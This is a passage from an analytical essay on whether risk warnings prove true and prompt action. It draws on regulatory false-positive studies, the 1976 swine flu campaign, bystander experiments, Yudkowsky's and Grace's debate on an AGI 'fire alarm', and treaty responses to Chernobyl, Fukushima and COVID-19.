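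Two of the three returned to the subject in the agency's second volume. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, accept a case as a regulatory false positive only if it meets two conditions. A regulator must have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence must show with at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. High confidence means a probability of 67% or more. Their list divides as follows:

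| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone depletion, acid rain, global warming |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, Southern corn leaf blight |

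Hansen and Tickner use nitrites to illustrate a trade-off. These preservatives can form cancer-causing compounds, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal kind of food poisoning. In the 1970s, American officials decided not to ban nitrites and made bacon producers use less. Hansen and Tickner reasonably regard this as good management rather than a scare.

The four false positives have little in common, and only two of them, saccharin and food irradiation, involved a warning about a technology. The United States required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that it does so by a mechanism that appears not to matter in humans. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after animals fed on irradiated food had fewer surviving young. They were slow to allow other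 uses, although reviews kept finding irradiated food safe. The third case was southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected the blight to ruin much of the harvest again. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed. The fourth case was a vaccination campaign against influenza.

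Hansen and Tickner found that four of 88 complaints about over-regulation, less than 5%, met their definition of a false positive, and they conclude that the fear of false positives is "misplaced". The figure does not support such a broad conclusion, because it does not measure the share of warnings that proved wrong.

The definition also leaves out every alarm that regulators resisted. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues suggested, from a study of 12 children, that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might be linked to autism. Large studies found no such link. The false alarm led many British parents to stop having their children vaccinated, but it does not count as a regulatory false positive because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

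Hansen and Tickner suggest that false positives are rare because regulators already try hard to avoid them, and because slow procedures and legal challenges stop regulators from acting on weak evidence. If so, acting on weaker evidence, as they recommend, would presumably produce more false positives.

### Cox's objection

The risk analyst Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false positives but objected to the criteria. In his view, Hansen and colleagues counted many risks as real without any demonstrated harm, either because scientists knew of no safe level of exposure or because regulators had deliberately assumed the worst. He said they accepted the danger of dioxin, a toxic by-product of some industrial processes, partly by assuming that children swallow contaminated soil, and treated some statistical associations as proof of cause. Under such criteria,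 a nonexistent risk could count as real, which might be why Hansen and colleagues found so few false positives.

One case on the list supports him. In 1998 authorities advised Sydney's residents to boil their tap water after tests seemed to show huge numbers of a parasite in a supply serving three million people. Hansen and colleagues classed the contamination as a real risk, although nobody found any increase in illness and specialists later disagreed about whether the parasite had been there.

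They answered Cox in the same journal in 2007. In the later chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and say they have made their method open enough for anyone to repeat. They remain confident in the main finding because they examined so many cases. A large number of cases reduces the effect of random mistakes, but it doesn't correct for a criterion that makes risks too easy to call real, since that criterion would have the same effect in all 88.

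Still, accepting Cox's objection would mostly move cases from "real" to "undecided", which would not make them false alarms. But if all 32 cases already in the undecided group proved harmless, the number of regulatory false positives could rise from the four accepted cases to as many as 36, or from 5% of the list to 41%.

### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one of them died after a forced march. The strain resembled the virus of 1918 and 1919, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. New strains tended to appear in small numbers late in one flu season and return as an epidemic in the next. Some experts thought that big epidemics occurred about every eleven years, and the last three had been in 1946, 1957 and 1968.

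On 24 March 1976, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population, about 200 million people, against swine flu. A member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed this. Researchers in England later gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor, but the campaign still went ahead.

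About 40 million people had received the swine flu vaccine before officials suspended the programme in December. By then doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and six patients had died. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Swine flu did not return anywhere that winter. Federal, state and local agencies had spent about $124 million, and more than 4,100 lawsuits probably cost about $100 million more.

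Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was a mistake given what scientists knew, and they add that the episode gave the country a nationwide system for tracking disease. Their argument supports making the vaccine more strongly than it supports giving it before anyone outside Fort Dix was known to be ill. But storing the vaccine until more cases appeared would also have been risky. In 1957 the epidemic arrived early, and doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before it spread widely.

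### Clues that a warning is true

The second step of the argument is that people could have recognized the true warnings at the time. The sociologist Allan Mazur tested this on health warnings that became public controversies in the United States between 1948 and 1971. According to an abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, he started from more than 40 existing case studies and planned to reassess them with decades of hindsight. The final study covered 31 cases, including fluoridated water, nuclear weapons testing and birth control pills, according to the publisher's description of his book. Resources for the Future's seminar announcement, *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*, also lists thalidomide, X-rays and asbestos.

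Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that Mazur judged 18 of the 31 warnings valid and 13 not. The best clue to whether a warning was true was its source. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at recognized institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings that appeared on their own were also more likely to be true than those that appeared when the news was already full of health scares. Neither the amount of coverage nor unusual efforts by journalists or campaigners to attract it were related to whether a warning was true.

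Someone relying on these clues would have missed some important warnings. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* made the pesticide DDT a public issue, was a writer rather than a research scientist, and her warning came soon after well-publicized scares about cranberries and thalidomide. Deane was a government inspector, and Szilard had no experimental result to show British officials when he approached them in 1935. Molina and Rowland's paper on CFCs fits Mazur's description of a true warning much better.

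Mazur also found the clues in the same 31 cases he used to measure them. Anyone who tries enough features on so few cases is likely to find one that looks useful by chance. It is plausible for other reasons that the source of a warning matters, but the idea needs testing on warnings from other periods.

A stronger clue is a very rare illness among people who share one exposure. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee describes three chemicals that regulators restricted promptly, each on evidence from four to seven patients. Two caused very rare cancers, and the third damaged men's fertility. Few harms are so distinctive, and even then regulators acted only after people had been hurt.

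Clarke and Eddy use the less reliable method of looking for the qualities of people whose warnings came true. One example is an analyst who predicted Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2018), a professional investor, objects that thousands of equally competent people are always warning that something is wrong with some company, and ignores most of them. A study of the people who were right will find that they were expert, stubborn and careful with data, but many who were wrong had the same qualities.

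### What a good source is worth

With some assumptions, Mazur's totals can illustrate how much a clue should change someone's mind. Suppose that 16 of his 31 warnings came from scientists and 15 from other people, and that the valid ones were divided as follows. Only the bottom row comes from Mazur, and the other rows are invented to fit his finding that scientists' warnings were valid more than twice as often as other people's.

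| Source | Valid | Not valid | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists (assumed) | 13 | 3 | 81% |
| Others (assumed) | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| All | 18 | 13 | 58% |

Scientists issued 13 of the 18 valid warnings (72%) but only 3 of the 13 mistaken ones (23%), so a valid warning was about 3.1 times as likely as a mistaken one to have come from a scientist. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, multiplies the odds that a warning is valid by this ratio. Those odds were 18 to 13 before considering the source, and multiplying them by 3.1 gives about 4.3 to 1, which is the 81% in the table.

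But Mazur's cases had all become national controversies, and most warnings never do. Suppose that only 5% of all warnings are true, which is again an assumed figure. The odds that a warning is true are then 1 to 19. A scientific source raises them to 3.1 to 19, or a probability of about 14%, while a warning from anyone else has about a 2% chance of being true. A scientific source made a warning very probably true in Mazur's sample, but here such a warning is still probably false because true warnings are so much rarer.

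### Why no collection gives a general rate

How often warnings were right is a separate question from how often societies recognized a danger in time. Answering the first requires a list of all warnings, including forgotten ones. Answering the second requires a list of all real dangers, including those nobody warned about and those that early action prevented. Nobody has either list, and the compilers of each existing collection chose cases for reasons related to the answer.

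| Collection | How a case got in | What the collection therefore lacks |
|---|---|---|
| *Late lessons*, 34 cases | Mostly well-known harms with late action | Warnings that came to nothing |
| Hansen and colleagues, 88 cases | Somebody complained of over-regulation | Rules that nobody disputed |
| Mazur, 31 cases | The warning became a public controversy | Warnings that the public ignored |
| Clarke and Eddy | The warning came true, or they think it will | Equally expert people who were wrong |

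Gee counts five of the 34 histories in *Late lessons* as examples of precaution, including Europe's ban on hormones in cattle feed. That 15% share mostly reflects what the editors were looking for.

Mazur's 58% is the most useful available figure because Edward Lawless, who had earlier assembled the cases, chose them because they were controversial, regardless of how they ended. But with only 31 cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 41% to 74%, even if they were a random sample of such controversies.

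Researchers also disagree about whether particular warnings were right. In 1959 Americans stopped buying cranberries after a scare about a weedkiller. *Resources* calls this a false alarm, while Hansen and colleagues list it as undecided. Hansen's team took at least seven of its alleged false alarms from Mazur's book and classed two of these, mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate, as real risks.

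A better study would select warnings by date instead of by outcome. Researchers could collect every warning about a technology that certain journals and newspapers published in, say, 1980, and have experts who do not know the study's purpose judge whether each one was right. That would show how often that year's warnings in those publications were right, but it would not count dangers that nobody mentioned.

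### When an uncertain warning is worth acting on

The third step of the argument, that acting costs less than waiting, is usually true of dangers that proved real. The European Environment Agency points out that the costs of prevention are visible and immediate, while the costs of doing nothing come later and fall on many people. This gives officials a reason to wait too long. But counting only the dangers that proved real leaves out the cost of acting on all the similar warnings that proved wrong.

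Suppose acting on a warning costs $1 billion and prevents a $20 billion loss if the danger is real. Acting on 100 warnings then costs $100 billion. If ten are true, this prevents $200 billion in losses, for a net gain of $100 billion. If only two are true, the result is a net loss of $60 billion, even though acting on those two cost $2 billion and prevented $40 billion in losses.

The general rule is the same test as for the recombinant DNA precautions, written as a formula. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *C* the cost of acting and *L* the loss that acting would avoid, acting pays when

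*p* > *C* / *L*.

In the example, *C* / *L* is 1/20, so a warning is worth acting on if it has more than a 5% chance of being true. Both warnings are probably false, but the scientist's warning with a 14% chance of being true is worth acting on, and the other one, with a 2% chance, is not.

The same rule applies to the swine flu campaign. The flu epidemic of 1957 had cost the United States about $7 billion and the one in 1968 about $3.9 billion, counting deaths, medical care and lost work. At the budgeted $135 million, a vaccination campaign that prevented all of such a loss would have been worth doing if the chance of an epidemic was above about 2% (using the 1957 loss) or 3.5% (using the 1968 loss). These thresholds are too low, because lawsuits raised the campaign's cost to about $225 million. If the vaccine had also prevented only half the loss (an assumed figure), the threshold would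 rise to between 6% and 12%. An expert in March 1976 could reasonably have put the chance of an epidemic above that, so the rule still supports the campaign, but by a smaller margin than under the original budget.

Even an unpopular theory can justify acting when the action would do very little harm. In 1854 the London doctor John Snow traced a cholera outbreak that killed about 500 people in ten days to a water pump in Broad Street. Most specialists believed that cholera spread through the air, and the Royal College of Physicians had called Snow's theory "untenable". On 7 September he recommended disabling the pump, and the authorities took off its handle the next day. The European Environment Agency notes that if he had been wrong, the main harm would have been angering and inconveniencing some residents. Even an official who gave his theory only a one in twenty chance of being right should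 therefore have agreed to disable the pump.

The same arithmetic explains why Rabi did not consider Fermi's 10 per cent remote, but it doesn't show which action to take. For many warnings, the best first step is research or monitoring, which costs little and may change *p* a great deal. Further study is the better choice when the answer will arrive before the harm does, though Clarke and Eddy are right that it can be an excuse for delay.

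The rule is least helpful for enormous losses with tiny probabilities. If the losses from a disaster would be a million times the cost of preventing it, a one-in-a-million chance is enough to justify acting, but nobody can reliably tell that chance from one in a billion. Anyone could then justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster. A government with a limited budget has to compare such a warning with better-supported warnings of other huge losses.

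## Whether people wait for a signal that it is acceptable to act

People look at how others are reacting before they act on an uncertain warning, and a group can ignore a danger that most of its members privately take seriously. The rule for acting on such a warning leaves this out, because it assumes that one person weighs the odds alone.

In what psychologists call *pluralistic ignorance*, people hide a doubt and mistake the silence of others, who are hiding the same doubt, for confidence. Suppose 80 of 100 students cannot follow a lecture. When the lecturer asks for questions, no hand goes up, so each lost student concludes that the others understand and keeps quiet too. The lecturer then runs an anonymous poll and puts the result on the screen. Each lost student already knew that she was confused, but because they all see the result together, it becomes common knowledge that most of the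 room is lost, and raising a hand is much easier.

### A room filling with smoke

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published the best-known experiment on this behaviour. As Gizmodo describes it, they telephoned male students at Columbia University and asked them to come in for a survey. The researchers left them in a room with the questionnaire, and within a minute smoke began to pour from a vent in the wall. Some students were alone, some sat with two other students, and some sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing.

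| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students |
| Three students | Somebody in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |
| One student and two passive actors | 1 student in 10 |

The 38% is the share of groups in which someone reported the smoke, not the share of students, as Academy 4SC's *The Smoky Room Experiment* has it. This makes the result more striking. If three students had each behaved as they would have alone, the chance of all three staying silent would have been 0.25³, or under 2%, so someone should have reported the smoke in about 98% of groups. To bring that down to 38%, each student's chance of reporting it would have to fall from 75% to about 15%. Of the ten students placed with actors, nine stayed the full six minutes, according to a passage from the paper in Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*.

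Grace (2021), in *Beyond fire alarms*, quotes what the students who stayed told the researchers afterwards. Many had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two, from different groups, thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. The students did not say they had been embarrassed, and almost all claimed to have paid little attention to the others in the room.

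EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* lists three possible reasons for such inaction. *Audience inhibition* is the fear of looking foolish in front of others. *Social influence* is treating other people's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. *Diffusion of responsibility* is the feeling that somebody else will deal with it. These reasons call for different remedies, since making concern respectable helps people who fear ridicule but not those who expect someone else to act.

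### Yudkowsky's argument

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, used the experiment to argue that people should not wait for a clear sign that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is near. AGI is AI that can do roughly the full range of tasks a human mind can.

Yudkowsky notes that fire alarms usually ring when there is no fire, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people who would sit through the smoke still get up for the alarm, and he concludes that it works mainly by removing the embarrassment of leaving. He thinks people mistake their worry about what others will think for doubt about the danger. He suggests that someone who gives AGI an even chance of arriving within some number of years, but hesitates to act, imagine that everyone else gives the same odds and agrees on what to do. If the hesitation disappears, it had little to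 do with when AGI will arrive.

Yudkowsky then argues that no event will serve as an alarm for AGI, because people can explain away every advance that falls short of it. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about computers, but also that chess needs less general intelligence than they had thought. The first tasks that machines master tend to be the ones whose difficulty people have most overestimated, so each success looks less impressive afterwards. Some leading researchers had said they would believe AGI was close when they could see how to build it, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when a machine's intelligence impressed them. Yudkowsky replies that by then AGI will be almost finished or already running.

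Yudkowsky does not trust expert forecasts to provide the missing signal. At one conference, a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people gave tentative answers. One said that programs would not reach 80 or 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding, on which they then scored 50 to 60%. Soon afterwards, a paper reported a score of about 70%.

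He also cites a survey of 352 AI researchers. Those asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance of it happening within 44 years, while those asked about every *occupation* gave a 50% chance within 121 years. The second group had first estimated dates for several specific occupations, which may have led them to give a later date for all occupations. Even so, forecasts that change this much with the wording are a poor reason to delay.

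Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who waits for general agreement will probably act too late to help much. If agreement did come early, many other people would already be doing the work. He also doubts that institutions that handle weak signs badly will handle stronger ones well.

### What Wilbur Wright said in 1901

Part of this argument is the historical claim that experts often think a breakthrough is distant when they are about to make it. In Yudkowsky's main example, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers achieved it two years later.

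The remark is genuine by Wilbur Wright's own account. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* reproduces a speech he gave in Paris on 5 November 1908, in which he confessed to telling Orville "that men would not fly for 50 years" and said he had avoided predictions ever since. He was recalling a private conversation from seven years earlier, and a modest joke would have suited an acceptance speech. In the version biographers report, he said "not within a thousand years".

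The circumstances of Wilbur's remark matter more than the number he gave. He made it on the way home from a miserable summer of testing, in which the brothers' new glider had produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. By Christmas they had built a wind tunnel, tested more than 200 wing shapes and found that the published tables of air pressure were unreliable. In the autumn of 1902 they made hundreds of successful glides. A year later, with the powered machine half assembled, Wilbur wrote to a friend that it was "far ahead of anything we have built before", according to American Heritage.

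Wilbur's pessimism came from one bad season and seems to have faded once he had better data. People outside the workshop lacked that data. On 9 October 1903, ten weeks before the first flight, a New York Times editorial guessed that a working flying machine would take one to ten million years. Fermi's estimate of 10 per cent for a chain reaction likewise came before anyone had counted the neutrons that fission releases. Both cases support Yudkowsky's narrower claim that progress depends on what the best-informed people know, and that everyone else finds out late.

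Two famous successes cannot show how often experts wrongly say a technology is far off. Yudkowsky accepts that people also said "fifty years" when the technology really was fifty years away. Expert pessimism is therefore weak evidence about the date in either direction, which is a good reason to prepare early but not a reason to think the danger is close.

### Grace's reply

Grace, who also wrote the studies of Szilard and Asilomar, agrees that people are less cautious in company than they should be, but she disagrees about the effect of alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant sitting with actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard a fire alarm waited until someone in a vest told them to go. When a Woolworths store in Manchester burned in 1979, all ten people who died had been in the restaurant, where some customers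 reportedly wanted to finish their meals. These are anecdotes, but they are enough to show that an alarm does not reliably free people from the influence of a group.

Grace thinks that when alarms do work, it is often for ordinary reasons. They wake people who are asleep, and the noise is unbearable. A school or employer may insist that everyone leave, so leaving shows obedience rather than fear. An alarm also gives nervous people a reason to cite for leaving other than their own fear.

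She also doubts that fear of seeming afraid is the real obstacle. People find it just as hard to correct a professor's equation in front of a class, to be the first to dance, or to wear a cape in public. She calls anyone hampered by being watched "groupstruck", whatever the reason. A calm group is also sometimes right. If two other people have seen the same wisp of vapour and aren't worried, that is some evidence it is harmless.

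Her alternative is a gradual process in which one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says yes, and a third goes to look. The history of recombinant DNA fits this well. Biologists took three years to get from Pollack's telephone call to a moratorium, and no single moment made worry acceptable. An example from fission supports Yudkowsky's view, since Lyman Briggs was openly afraid of having to explain to Congress why he had listened to recent immigrants.

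Grace is probably right that societies seldom get an alarm and often act without one, but they might still act sooner with one. Three years was fast enough for a danger that turned out to be slight, but it might be too slow for a technology that changes every few months.

The most useful part of Grace's essay suggests substitutes for an alarm. People can cite a survey of experts more comfortably than their own unease. A company can give one employee the authority to stop a project, much like a fire warden's. Somebody far from the emergency can write the rule beforehand, as when a dean, without looking frightened, orders students to evacuate whenever the bell rings. Capability triggers for AI use the same idea. Grace also suggests that individuals decide in advance what would make them act, although a private rule is easy to put off. In *Pulling the Fire Alarm*, a 2026 forum post, a software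 engineer describes first considering such a step more than three years earlier. The engineer felt ready only after several more advances, and after their employer told them to stop writing code by hand and leave it to AI.

### Later evidence on bystanders

Another of Latané and Darley's experiments helps distinguish between the explanations. Students in separate rooms joined a group discussion in which they could hear the other participants but not see them. The other voices were recordings, and in one of them a participant seemed to have a seizure. McGill University reports the share of students who went for help, which can be used to calculate how likely a real group would have been to get help if each member had decided separately.

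| Other witnesses the student could hear | Share who sought help | Chance that at least one witness would |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| One | 62% | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 84% |

Each student was less likely to help as the number of witnesses grew, but a victim would have been about equally likely to get help from someone. FORRT's *Bystander Effect* adds that personality and background made little difference. Grace uses this experiment against the embarrassment theory, because nobody could see whether a student had reacted. The experiment does show that people hold back for reasons other than embarrassment. But in the smoke-filled room, where the students could see each other, groups of three were far less likely to report the smoke than a student alone. Seeing others stay calm seems to discourage action more than sharing responsibility does, although the two emergencies were different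 and the samples were small.

In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues statistically combined the results of several decades of bystander experiments (a *meta-analysis*). They confirmed that people help less when others are present, but found that the effect is smaller in clearly dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues later watched security camera recordings of 219 street arguments and fights in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and somebody was more likely to intervene when more people were there.

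This evidence refutes the popular idea that crowds do nothing. It weakens Yudkowsky's analogy less, because a street fight is hard to misread, while smoke and AI are open to interpretation. A bigger weakness in the analogy is that the students were strangers who had six minutes and barely spoke, while researchers who worry about a technology have years to talk, publish and find allies.

### ChatGPT and the 2023 statement on extinction

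OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that some people saw this as a partial alarm, because it made the public aware of what AI could do and was followed by much more attention to safety. ChatGPT could also hold a sensible conversation. In 2017 Yudkowsky had imagined sceptics still saying, shortly before AGI, that no machine could do this.

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful AI systems for six months, but no leading laboratory did. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI,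 Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organizers said that people found it hard to voice such fears, and that they wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts shared them. This was an attempt to create the kind of signal that Yudkowsky had said would never come.

The statement of May 2023 largely succeeded in making concern respectable. Five months later, in November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England, officially recognizing that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. It is unclear how much the statement contributed to this, because ChatGPT and its more capable successor GPT-4 had already alarmed many people, and the British prime minister had met the heads of the main companies a few days before the statement appeared. AI researchers had also been concerned for years. In a survey that Grace had helped to run years earlier,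 the median researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The main change in 2023 was in who would express such concern publicly, as one would expect if pluralistic ignorance had been part of the problem.

Yudkowsky was right that no sign would end the argument. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, kept dismissing fears of extinction, and other critics called them a distraction from harms AI was already causing, as Yudkowsky had predicted. But he was too pessimistic about when such fears would become respectable, since prime ministers and company heads were discussing extinction long before anyone agreed that AGI existed.

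Once concern about AI became respectable, it led to some action, though much less than the statement's wording might suggest. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on makers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, but lawmakers added most of those duties after ChatGPT's release. The companies whose heads signed the statement kept building more capable models.

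Embarrassment was evidently not the only obstacle. Everyone who hears a fire alarm knows to go outside, but the 2023 statement contained a warning but no proposed response. Grace pointed out in 2021 that even people who agree that it is time to act may disagree about how drastic the action should be. Signatories could favour a pause, a licensing system or simply more research. People also lose nothing by leaving a smoky room, whereas a company that stops work alone falls behind its competitors. The list of famous names may even have encouraged some people to assume that somebody else was dealing with the problem.

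## Whether shocking events lead to action

Many people who worry about AI expect a "warning shot", a disaster that makes the larger danger vivid and persuades governments to act where statements by experts have not. For this to work, the disaster has to happen while there is still time to prevent something worse, people have to understand what it shows, and the response has to fit the larger danger.

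Suppose there is an 80% chance that a warning shot happens, a 50% chance that people then interpret it correctly, and a 50% chance that governments that have interpreted it correctly respond appropriately. The chance of all three is 20%. These figures are invented, but they show why someone can confidently expect a warning shot and still doubt that it will help.

### Policy windows

In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon explained why attention to a problem often leads to no action. He described three largely independent streams of activity: people notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and elections, lobbying and the public mood change what governments are willing to do. Major change becomes possible in a *policy window*, a short period when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide.

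A disaster can make a problem obvious overnight, but it does not provide a solution, and most opportunities for policy change pass unused. Specialists may need to prepare solutions in advance, because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016).

The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is one shocking event that led to action. The tanker ran onto a reef in Alaska in March 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later, in August 1990. AI Impacts lists the gradual introduction of double hulls for oil tankers among the results. American officials had argued for double bottoms, a similar design, since the 1970s.

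### Three nuclear accidents and a pandemic

If governments responded in proportion to harm, COVID-19 would have produced by far the strongest response of the four disasters below.

| Event | Harm | Main international response | Time from the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Too small to measure | Voluntary guidelines | Five to six years |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | About 30 deaths within three months, and perhaps 9,000 later from cancer | Treaties on warning and assistance | Five months |
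| | | Treaty on reactor safety | Eight years |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | More than 160,000 people fled; an estimated 130 later cancer deaths | Voluntary action plan | Six months |
| | | Non-binding declaration | Nearly four years |
| COVID-19, declared an emergency in January 2020 | Many millions of deaths | Amended health regulations | Over four years |
| | | Pandemic treaty, adopted but not yet open for signature | Over five years |

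The number of people who fled Fukushima comes from The Japan Times (2015). The estimates of deaths from the nuclear accidents come from AI Impacts, which notes that the figure of 9,000 is disputed.

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a reactor partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. American companies reacted quickly and by December 1979 had founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. Companies had already cancelled many planned plants before the accident, though people often blame it for ending the construction of American reactors.

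After the Three Mile Island accident, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States jointly asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body through which governments cooperate on nuclear power, to have a treaty prepared, even though the harm had stayed within one country. According to OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), governments thought a treaty would take too long and decided to write advice first. The IAEA issued guidelines on helping other countries in an emergency (1984) and on reporting accidents whose effects could cross borders (1985).

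### Why Chernobyl produced two treaties in five months

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. On 21 May the IAEA's board decided to have two treaties drafted. Experts from 62 countries had finished both drafts by mid-August, after five weeks, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*. Governments adopted the treaties on 26 September, and the one on early notification took effect a month later.

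The treaties were agreed quickly for several reasons. The fallout had crossed many borders, so governments far from the Soviet Union felt directly threatened. Both sides in the Cold War already belonged to the IAEA, and both Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev called for international action on nuclear safety. Guidelines written after Three Mile Island already covered the treaties' two subjects. In Kingdon's terms, Three Mile Island had led specialists to prepare the proposal, and Chernobyl, seven years later, created the political conditions for adopting it.

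The treaties also required very little. A government had to tell other countries about an accident that might affect them and cooperate in arranging help, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons was optional. Cameron (2009), in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl*, calls the treaties a considerable achievement but observes that they show how determined governments were to keep control of nuclear matters at home.

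Neither treaty made reactors safer. In 1989, 17 or 18 reactors of Chernobyl's dangerous design were still running in the Soviet Union. A treaty on preventing accidents, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, followed only in June 1994. It relies on governments reporting to one another every three years and has no penalties. At the April 2005 review, the parties concluded that every country attending was complying. Japan was a party, and the Fukushima disaster happened six years later.

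### Why later disasters produced weaker agreements

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. An early draft of the IAEA's response would have had countries "commit to periodically invite" international inspections. In the final draft, countries were only "strongly encouraged to voluntarily host" inspections (Ahram Online, *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened*). Germany called the result disappointing. *'Too weak'* (Kimball, 2011) lists China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States among the countries that preferred to leave safety to national governments.

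Switzerland tried again in December 2013, proposing an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. New plants would have to be designed to avoid long-term contamination outside the site. The same aim would apply to existing plants, which could have meant expensive alterations to old reactors. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* reports that opponents argued parliaments would take years to ratify an amendment. IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) records that the parties could not agree and instead adopted a declaration, under which existing plants should be improved where "reasonably practicable or achievable".

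National responses to Fukushima were much stronger. Japan shut down all its reactors, though it later restarted some, and Germany passed a law to close its own by 2022. Nearly every country with nuclear plants also reassessed their safety or promised to, and some made changes as a result. Counting treaties would miss most of what governments did.

COVID-19 produced a weaker result relative to its size. Governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted one on 20 May 2025 (WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025)). But they left out the most contentious part, an annex on sharing dangerous germs and the vaccines made from them, and countries cannot sign the treaty until they have adopted it. In September 2026, one of the treaty's original negotiators warned against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing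 Momentum* (2026)). Governments now aim to finish the annex by May 2027, more than seven years after the emergency began (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)).

The annex is hard to agree on because it decides who gets vaccines in the next pandemic. The burden each measure placed on governments explains the four cases fairly well. Governments quickly accepted a duty to warn one another, took eight years to agree on a safety treaty without penalties, and refused to bind themselves to improving old reactors.

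### Mad cow disease and genetically modified food

A shock can also turn people against a technology that had little to do with it. Mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease, spread among British cattle in the 1980s because farmers fed them the remains of other cattle. In March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a form of it from beef. Over the next three years, opposition to genetically modified food rose by more than ten percentage points in many European countries. Supermarkets removed genetically modified products, and national bans led to an unofficial European moratorium.

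Genetic modification had played no part in the disease, so the disease was no evidence that modified crops were harmful. The most likely link is that officials had spent years assuring the public that British beef was safe, which made people less willing to trust their assurances about an unfamiliar food. It was sensible to trust food regulators less after 1996.

It is uncertain how much of the change mad cow disease caused. AI Impacts connects the rise in opposition with the cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997. Another possible cause is the American shipments of modified soya that began reaching Europe in late 1996. But if the disease did contribute, the case shows that a shock can produce strong and lasting action against the wrong target.

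### Five conditions and very few cases

Writers on AI governance have proposed five conditions that make an international agreement likely after a warning shot: an institution that can organize negotiations already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests are aligned, and a solution is ready. The table applies these conditions to the four disasters, though several entries are debatable.

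| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Slight | Yes |
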